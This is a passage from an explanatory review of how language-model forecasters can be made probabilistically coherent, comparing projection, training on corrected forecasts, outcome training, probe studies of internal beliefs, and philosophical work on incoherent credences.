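Training can keep forecasts close to the original ones without using outcomes. To avoid degenerate solutions, Pres and colleagues recommend limiting drift from the original model or training for consistency alongside the usual objectives. Suppose, for example, that training minimises the squared changes to a negation pair plus λ times half the violation. Moving each forecast by m towards coherence adds 2m² to the first term and subtracts λm from the second, so the best move is λ/4, or half the violation if that is smaller. With λ at 0.3, training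 would completely remove any violation up to 0.15, moving the pair to its Euclidean projection.

On the training questions, the remedy would therefore turn the model into a fast approximation of projection, with the same guarantee for total squared error but still none for the target question. It would keep an informative forecaster from drifting to 0.5. It would not correct a dogmatic forecaster whose answers already cohere, because leaving them unchanged incurs no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B is close to being such a forecaster. Before any coherence training, its median profit was 0.0001 across several relations within a single format, yet most of its forecasts were close to 0 or 1.

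Drawing many relations at random makes cheating harder. A mixture of relations exposes a forecaster that always answers 0.5, and it should also prevent the trade-off in the betting trial, where correcting negation made conjunctions worse. Andrews notes that developers can easily generate such tests in large numbers. But a dogmatic forecaster passes every such test, as does one that treats all atoms as equally likely.

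An adversary can concentrate the tests where the model is weakest. Andrews suggests having a second model write new questions based on earlier results, though nobody seems to have tried this on forecasts. Dragonevskiy tested a simpler version, in which a small network divided a betting budget between four pairs of related claims and four decoy pairs of unrelated claims. The pairs were not labeled, but the network learned to put 75% of its budget on the related ones, up from about half. The model trained against this network was about as coherent as one trained against the best possible bets, and 83.6% accurate on facts. However, its accuracy on chain questions was only 73.5%, so training against a learned opponent may be less stable.

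An adversary that looks only for guaranteed profits earns nothing against a coherent forecaster, even an ignorant one. It would have to bet on actual events to profit from that ignorance, and settling those bets requires known outcomes, as the Brier term does. Keeping forecasts close to the originals can preserve knowledge the model already has, and training on relations between questions or against an adversary can make the forecasts more thoroughly coherent. Of the four remedies, only outcome scores add information about the world.

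### Training on corrected forecasts

A developer could also correct a model's forecasts, using ArbitrageForecaster or projection, and then train the model to reproduce the corrected versions. This is close to the third option that Pres and colleagues describe. They cite Akyürek and colleagues (2024), who did something similar for a single round to spread newly learned facts to related claims. According to Andrews, Betz and Richardson had already shown in a 2023 experiment that self-training improves the probabilistic coherence of language models trained on synthetic data.

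Training the forecaster to be coherent is attractive mainly because it can take far fewer model calls than nesting ArbitrageForecaster four deep, which takes millions for every question. A developer could instead apply ArbitrageForecaster once to each of 1,000 training questions, train the model on the corrected forecasts, and repeat the process with the new model. At 49 calls per question, four rounds would take about 196,000 calls plus the training itself, and each forecast afterwards would take only one call. If the model learned each round's corrections perfectly and also applied them to related questions, its forecasts after the fourth round would match those from nesting four deep.

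Training on corrected forecasts would also teach the model any errors that the correction introduced. Paleka and colleagues applied their corrections only at inference time, and correcting negation made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. A model that learned those corrected forecasts perfectly would be equally inaccurate. Forecasts from the paraphrase correction would have been better targets. Averaging log-odds would also spread unjustified certainty from one wording of a question to another, and the next round of training would start with that error.

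As in that trial, any gain in accuracy could come from averaging several answers rather than from the logical relations. A fair test would train a second model on the plain average of the same number of repeated answers and compare the two models on resolved questions.

### Training on outcomes or calibration alone

Training that doesn't aim for coherence might still improve it, since true probabilities are coherent. Chandak and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only its answers to individual questions. The training data included about 50,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

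They then ran the consistency tests that Paleka and colleagues had built from questions resolving by 2028. In the main text, they report that consistency improved by 44% on the betting measure and 19% on the statistical one. In the appendix, they report smaller improvements of 15% and 4%, with violations of negation increasing by 46% and 37%. The overall gain is therefore uncertain, and it didn't extend to every relation. Part of it may also reflect less extreme forecasts, because the betting measure gives more weight to violations near 0 and 1.

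In Dragonevskiy's experiment, training on facts alone raised the model's accuracy from 55.3% to 83.2% but did not make it more coherent. The mean profit on transitivity rose from 0.0036 to 0.020, and the negation profit also rose, though by less than the variation between runs. When training also scored the negation of each claim, the negation profit fell to less than half its original value. Outcome training seems more likely to make related answers agree when it also covers the related questions.

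Calibration can also improve while coherence gets worse. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version further trained on human feedback. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325 with the extra training, but deviation from the conjunction rule grew by 15%. The comparison used only 200 questions per test and one pair of models, so it is weak evidence about such training in general. Matta and colleagues say that fine-tuning to reduce violations of conjunction or entailment is unexplored.

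Fine-tuning for calibration can also mean training a model to generate random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt, as Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) did with twelve models in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. The error typically fell by a factor of two to four on types of distribution absent from the training, although some models became worse at arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues also tested how varied the models' answers were and their general abilities, but did not measure whether probabilities for related events were coherent. A model could learn to draw numbers from a normal distribution on request and still give an event and its negation probabilities that sum to 1.2.

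## Tests of whether imposed and learned coherence differ

Training a forecaster to be coherent is riskier than projecting its answers, so it is worth doing only if it has some advantage that projection lacks. One view is that it has none, because Dutch books and proper scores depend on the published numbers and not on how they were produced. Projection's guarantee also holds whatever process produced the original forecasts. If a corrected model and a naturally coherent one publish the same numbers, people who bet or plan using those numbers have no reason to prefer either model.

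On the other view, a model uses its probabilities not only to publish forecasts but also to explain them, answer follow-up questions and, when it works as an agent, make decisions. Projection gives 0.45 for both questions in the election pair, but the reasoning trace for the 5% question still supports 0.50, and the model may still act as if the chance were 0.50. Yuan and colleagues regard incoherent forecasts as one case of a wider failure to maintain a coherent model of the world, but their own repair does not change GPT-5.1. The second model writes no reasons for its revised forecast, so the only explanation available is the one GPT-5.1 wrote for the old number.

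A system may use some probabilities to compute its forecasts without publishing them. Potash gives the example of Scientist AI, the research organisation LawZero's design for a system that predicts without acting. It can answer a question by averaging over possible hidden explanations, using its own probability for each explanation and for the answer given that explanation. Inconsistencies among those intermediate probabilities affect the answer before anyone can correct it.

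The two views agree about the questions inside a corrected group, so a test has to look elsewhere.

| Test | Forecaster corrected afterwards | Forecaster that has learned coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Relations outside the correction | may improve, stay the same or get worse | should improve too |
| New wordings and irrelevant remarks | corrected forecasts can still shift | forecasts should stay the same |
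| Separate sessions | groups corrected separately can disagree | forecasts should agree without a shared record |
| Written reasons | still support the old number | should support the published number |
| Decisions | may follow the old number | should follow the published number |

A defender of the first view can answer a failure on any of the first three tests by correcting more questions together, so the dispute over those tests is largely about how much computation to use. That answer doesn't work for the last two tests, because projection doesn't change explanations or an agent's actions.

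### Relations outside the correction

Correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for negation with a betting-based method made its forecasts for conjunctions worse. Training on outcomes, however, reduced coherence violations that the training did not penalise. No study has tested a corrected forecaster and a trained one on the same held-out relations.

Potash's test would be a demanding choice. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and some of the sources have a short track record. From all the information given, the probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful works out at 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability should be

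0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The model gives each of these probabilities in a separate call. Every model's probabilities for the hidden possibilities typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, but the models' forecasts matched the weighted average less closely. On items that described the sources only in words and linked several claims, the average gap was 0.64 in log-odds for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or roughly 15 and 19 percentage points for a forecast near 0.5. Correcting negations and partitions would barely change these answers and would leave the larger inconsistency in place. It is unknown whether coherence training on simple relations would carry over to this one.

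### New wordings and irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar used seven versions of the irrelevant note they added to their prompts, each presented as a remark from the person requesting the forecast. They tested the notes with GPT-OSS-120B on the 14 next-day events from their basic survey.

| What the requester mentions | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| A gut feeling that the probability is around 70%, while admitting to knowing little about forecasting | one of the two largest increases |
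| Feeling really optimistic | one of the two largest increases |
| Being scared of what the stock might do next | significant increase |
| A phone battery at 70% | significant increase |
| Having had coffee that morning | significant increase |
| Having about 10% of their savings in the company | significant increase |
| Loving gambling and big risks | not listed among the significant increases |

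The notes that raised incoherence about tenfold would have increased the profit from 0.0021 to roughly 0.02 per unit staked, which corresponds to an error of about two percentage points on the worst event.

A small pull towards an irrelevant number is enough to make forecasts incoherent. If the gut-feeling note moves every answer a twentieth of the way towards 0.70, forecasts for the four basic ranges that used to sum to 1 will sum to 1.09, and a bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each range will earn at least 0.0225. The optimistic note is harder to dismiss as irrelevant, because the requester might know something about the stock. However, a forecaster who treated it as evidence would raise the forecasts for some ranges and lower the others by the same total, which would keep them coherent.

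Adding relevant information can also make forecasts less coherent. Adding the share of past returns in each range reduced the arbitrage profit, but naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. Instructions to count the past returns in each range, use those shares as starting estimates and then apply judgment also raised it a lot. The starting estimates would be coherent, so the increase presumably comes from applying judgment separately to each question.

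Projection would remove the incoherence within each set of 14 forecasts but not the influence of the note. Suppose a model gives an event and its negation 0.40 and 0.60, and the note moves each forecast a tenth of the way towards 0.70, to 0.43 and 0.61. Projection then gives 0.41 and 0.59, which are coherent but still differ from the forecasts without the note. A fair comparison would give the notes to a model corrected by projection and to one trained to be coherent, and measure how far each one's forecasts move, but nobody has published this experiment.

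Potash's three wordings show why models may need different remedies. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds. Most of GLM's gap varied with the wording, and the part that persisted across wordings was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. Gemini's persistent part was 0.28. Averaging over wordings should therefore help GLM much more. A fixed formula is unlikely to correct Gemini's persistent errors, because their size and direction varied from item to item.

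### Separate sessions

GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when all 14 questions shared a prompt, but learned coherence must also hold when questions are asked separately. The closest result to a positive one comes from Dragonevskiy's small model. After training on betting profits, its probabilities for each new factual claim and its negation nearly summed to 1, but it wrote no reasoning before answering, did no searches and made no forecasts.

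Written reasoning makes it harder for separate sessions with the same model and the same facts to agree on a probability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probabilities after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variance in a model's answers to one case.

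A forecaster that has learned coherence would have to give compatible answers to related questions, however it reached them. Testing this requires a model trained for coherence that searches and reasons about each question separately.

### Agreement between a number and its reasons

The same experiment suggests that written reasoning affects the final number. Earlier work found that forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins. Both findings can hold, because the facts of a case can determine the typical forecast while the reasoning moves individual answers around it. But the earlier work also found that the written reasons omitted some influences on the forecasts, so even an uncorrected number may not match its explanation.

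Researchers could measure how well a forecast matches its reasoning trace by removing the number from the trace, asking an independent reader what probability the text supports, and comparing that estimate with the original and corrected forecasts. Nobody appears to have done this for a coherence repair. Projection would probably move well-argued forecasts away from the reader's estimate and careless ones toward it. Asking the model to write a new explanation for the corrected number would make the text and the number agree too easily, since a model can usually write a plausible case for 0.45 as well as for 0.50.

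### Decisions taken from the forecasts

Smolin and Wilder's main experiment tested whether a model's decisions follow its stated probabilities. They used nine models and 500 cases each from medical screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered three questions about probability and made 13 decisions, each in response to a separate prompt.

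Many of the decisions were the same choice in different forms. The model might be told to act if the probability was above 20%, offered a bet that gains four points if the event happens and loses one otherwise, or penalised four times as heavily for a missed case as for a false alarm. In all three forms, maximising the expected result means acting when the probability is above 20%.

The analysis supposes that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all of a model's answers to a case. For each kind of decision, the chance of acting rises with z:

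ln(P(act) / P(not act)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z)), with β above 0.

If this is right, z estimated from the probability answers should predict the decisions, and z estimated from the decisions should predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable, and when the choice was a bet, they often acted only at a higher probability.

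This indirectly supports the second view. If a capable model acts on roughly the probability it states, correcting only the published number will sometimes make its actions conflict with the published forecast. Suppose the model should act when the chance of a win by at least 5% exceeds 0.47. It states 0.50 and acts, but the published forecast of 0.45 implies that it shouldn't. A direct test would put the corrected forecast in the model's prompt and check whether its decisions change. If they do, imposed coherence can affect decisions.

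The study also estimates z for one event at a time, without testing whether the values for related events are coherent. A model could have a z of 0.60 for both an event and its negation, and act predictably on both values. It would then pay $0.60 for a ticket on each and lose $0.20 whether or not the event happened.

### Evidence from inside models

Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not meaningfully correspond to true beliefs. A model can give coherent probabilities for an event and its negation by subtracting its first answer from 1. A model might also represent coherent probabilities internally but lose the coherence when it writes them down.

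In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for such hidden probabilities in Gemma-2-9b-instruct, a small open-weight model. They used questions about dice because the true probabilities are known. For each question, they took the model's embedding, the list of numbers it computes just before choosing the first word of its answer.

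They then trained a second network to compress each embedding into ten numbers and rebuild the embedding from them. They also trained it to produce the embedding of the complementary question, such as rolling anything but a 5 instead of rolling a 5, when the sign of the first number was flipped. The log-odds of an event and its negation differ only in sign, so the researchers treated the first number as log-odds and converted it to a probability. The training used neither the true probabilities nor Gemma's stated answers.

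| Probabilities for 480 new dice events | Average miss from a sum of 1 | Mean squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's stated answers | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, each divided by the pair's sum | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-flip step | 0.346 | 0.114 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than Gemma's answers but no more accurate, and simple division did at least as well. Most of the coherence disappeared without the sign-flip step, so it depended on the constraint the researchers imposed. The results show that a network trained for the purpose can extract fairly coherent probabilities from the embeddings, but not that Gemma uses those probabilities. The natural test is to edit the internal values and see whether the stated answers become more coherent, which Zhu and colleagues leave to future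 work.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) compare probabilities for single statements with probabilities for conditional ones in 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to sort statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" examples concern invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in the country of Jamoates. Each statement gets three probabilities that sum to 1, so a low probability that it is true does not require a high probability that it is false.

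The conditional statement "Given x, P" is neither true nor false if x is false. Otherwise, it has the same value as P. Suppose P has a 0.80 probability of being true, 0.10 of being false and 0.10 of being neither, and x independently has a 0.30 probability of being false. The conditional is then true with probability 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, false with probability 0.07 and neither with probability 0.37. The ordinary conditional probability excludes the "neither" cases, giving 0.56 / 0.63, or 0.89. Dies and colleagues use 0.56, so a low value can mean that x is doubtful rather than that x counts against P.

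Their main measure, belief stability, considers every other statement x that a model doesn't disbelieve. It is the share of these statements that leave the model's belief in P above a threshold when added as conditions. To check coherence, they asked whether one joint distribution over the values of P and x could produce all nine probabilities for P, x and the conditional. At most 0.21% of the pairs passed exactly in any combination of model and dataset. They then measured the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, as the root-mean-square change per probability. The median distance was 0.015 for statements about city locations, 0.052 for medical uses of drugs and 0.062 for word definitions.

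Dies and colleagues call these adjustments modest, but spreading a violation over nine numbers makes it look smaller. Suppose P is true with probability 0.80, false with probability 0.10 and neither with probability 0.10, and x is false with probability 0.05. Suppose also that the conditional is true with probability 0.90, false with probability 0.02 and neither with probability 0.08. The conditional's probability of being true can't exceed P's, so the violation is 0.10, but the distance is 0.029. If all violations had this form, the median distances for drugs and definitions would correspond to violations of about 0.18 and 0.21.

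Some of the coherence may also come from the probes. Dies and colleagues trained them on labels that follow the three-valued rules, so a probe that learned the labels well would give nearly coherent probabilities whatever the model believed. The distance from coherence was smallest for city locations, where the facts are most clear-cut, which fits this explanation. Probabilities from a simpler type of probe departed further from coherence. The researchers treat the probabilities as estimates of how much the model's representations support a statement, not as direct observations of its beliefs.

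The probes have some connection to behaviour. Among beliefs of similar strength, the less stable ones moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them in 30 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, although the 95% interval was entirely above zero in only 11. This result concerns stability, not coherence. The most informative test of whether imposed and learned coherence differ would run the same probes on a model before and after coherence training. Correcting forecasts afterwards leaves the internal activations unchanged, so of the two methods, only training could make them more coherent.

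### Repairing beliefs or returning to the evidence

Philosophers have debated a related question about people, whose credences (degrees of belief) are never fully coherent. According to Babic, Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel hold that imperfect reasoners ought to be approximately coherent, as measured by how far their credences are from the closest coherent ones. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek summarises the argument of Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* that some small move towards coherence is certain to make incoherent credences both more accurate and less open to Dutch books. Konek thinks the argument needs a small change.

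The election pair shows that even a partial repair is worthwhile. Moving halfway to the projection, from (0.40, 0.50) to (0.425, 0.475), halves the arbitrage profit from 0.05 to 0.025. It also lowers the total squared error by at least 0.00375 in every outcome, which is three quarters of the reduction that full projection guarantees.

However, many vectors besides the nearest coherent one also meet this guarantee. For example, the pair (0.49, 0.41) has a lower total squared error than the original forecasts in every outcome. There is no logical reason to prefer any one of these vectors as a description of the election.

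The best-supported forecasts may not be among those guaranteed to beat the original. Suppose a second look at the polls shows that the 0.50 came from a misread headline, and that the evidence supports (0.42, 0.20). This pair does worse than the original if the candidate wins by 5% or more, so it isn't guaranteed to beat it. But if those are the true probabilities, projection reduces the squared distance from them only from 0.090 to 0.063. Incoherence shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but it takes evidence to find out which. Projection is therefore a sensible default when looking again is impossible or too expensive, but there is no particular reason to think its result is what the evidence supports.

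Incoherence can at least show which forecasts to recheck. In every model that Potash tested, answers with a gap above 0.5 in log-odds had two to five times the error of answers with a gap below 0.1. Part of this is unavoidable, since two conflicting answers to one question can't both be close to the truth. A rule that always splits the difference ignores that the more accurate answer depended on the model. In the high-gap cases, the weighted average over hidden possibilities was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

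A further problem is that the standard rule for updating on new evidence assumes coherent starting credences. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, extend a Dutch-book argument to work out what a good updating plan should achieve when the starting credences are incoherent. Babic objects to the wider programme, arguing that comparisons between incoherent reasoners depend too much on luck.

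Luck can affect how large a coherence violation becomes once an event is resolved. For example, a forecaster gives event E a probability of 0.10, but gives "A and E" and "not A and E" 0.06 each, so their sum is 0.02 too high. It gives "not E" 0.90, divided equally between A and "not A". If E happens, dividing by 0.10 gives A and "not A" 0.60 each, and their sum is now 0.20 too high. If E doesn't happen, both get 0.50 and the violation disappears.

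Projecting the forecasts before the update would prevent the larger violation, but only if the forecaster updates from the projected forecasts. A system that publishes the corrected forecasts but keeps reasoning from the originals would start the next update with the same incoherence.
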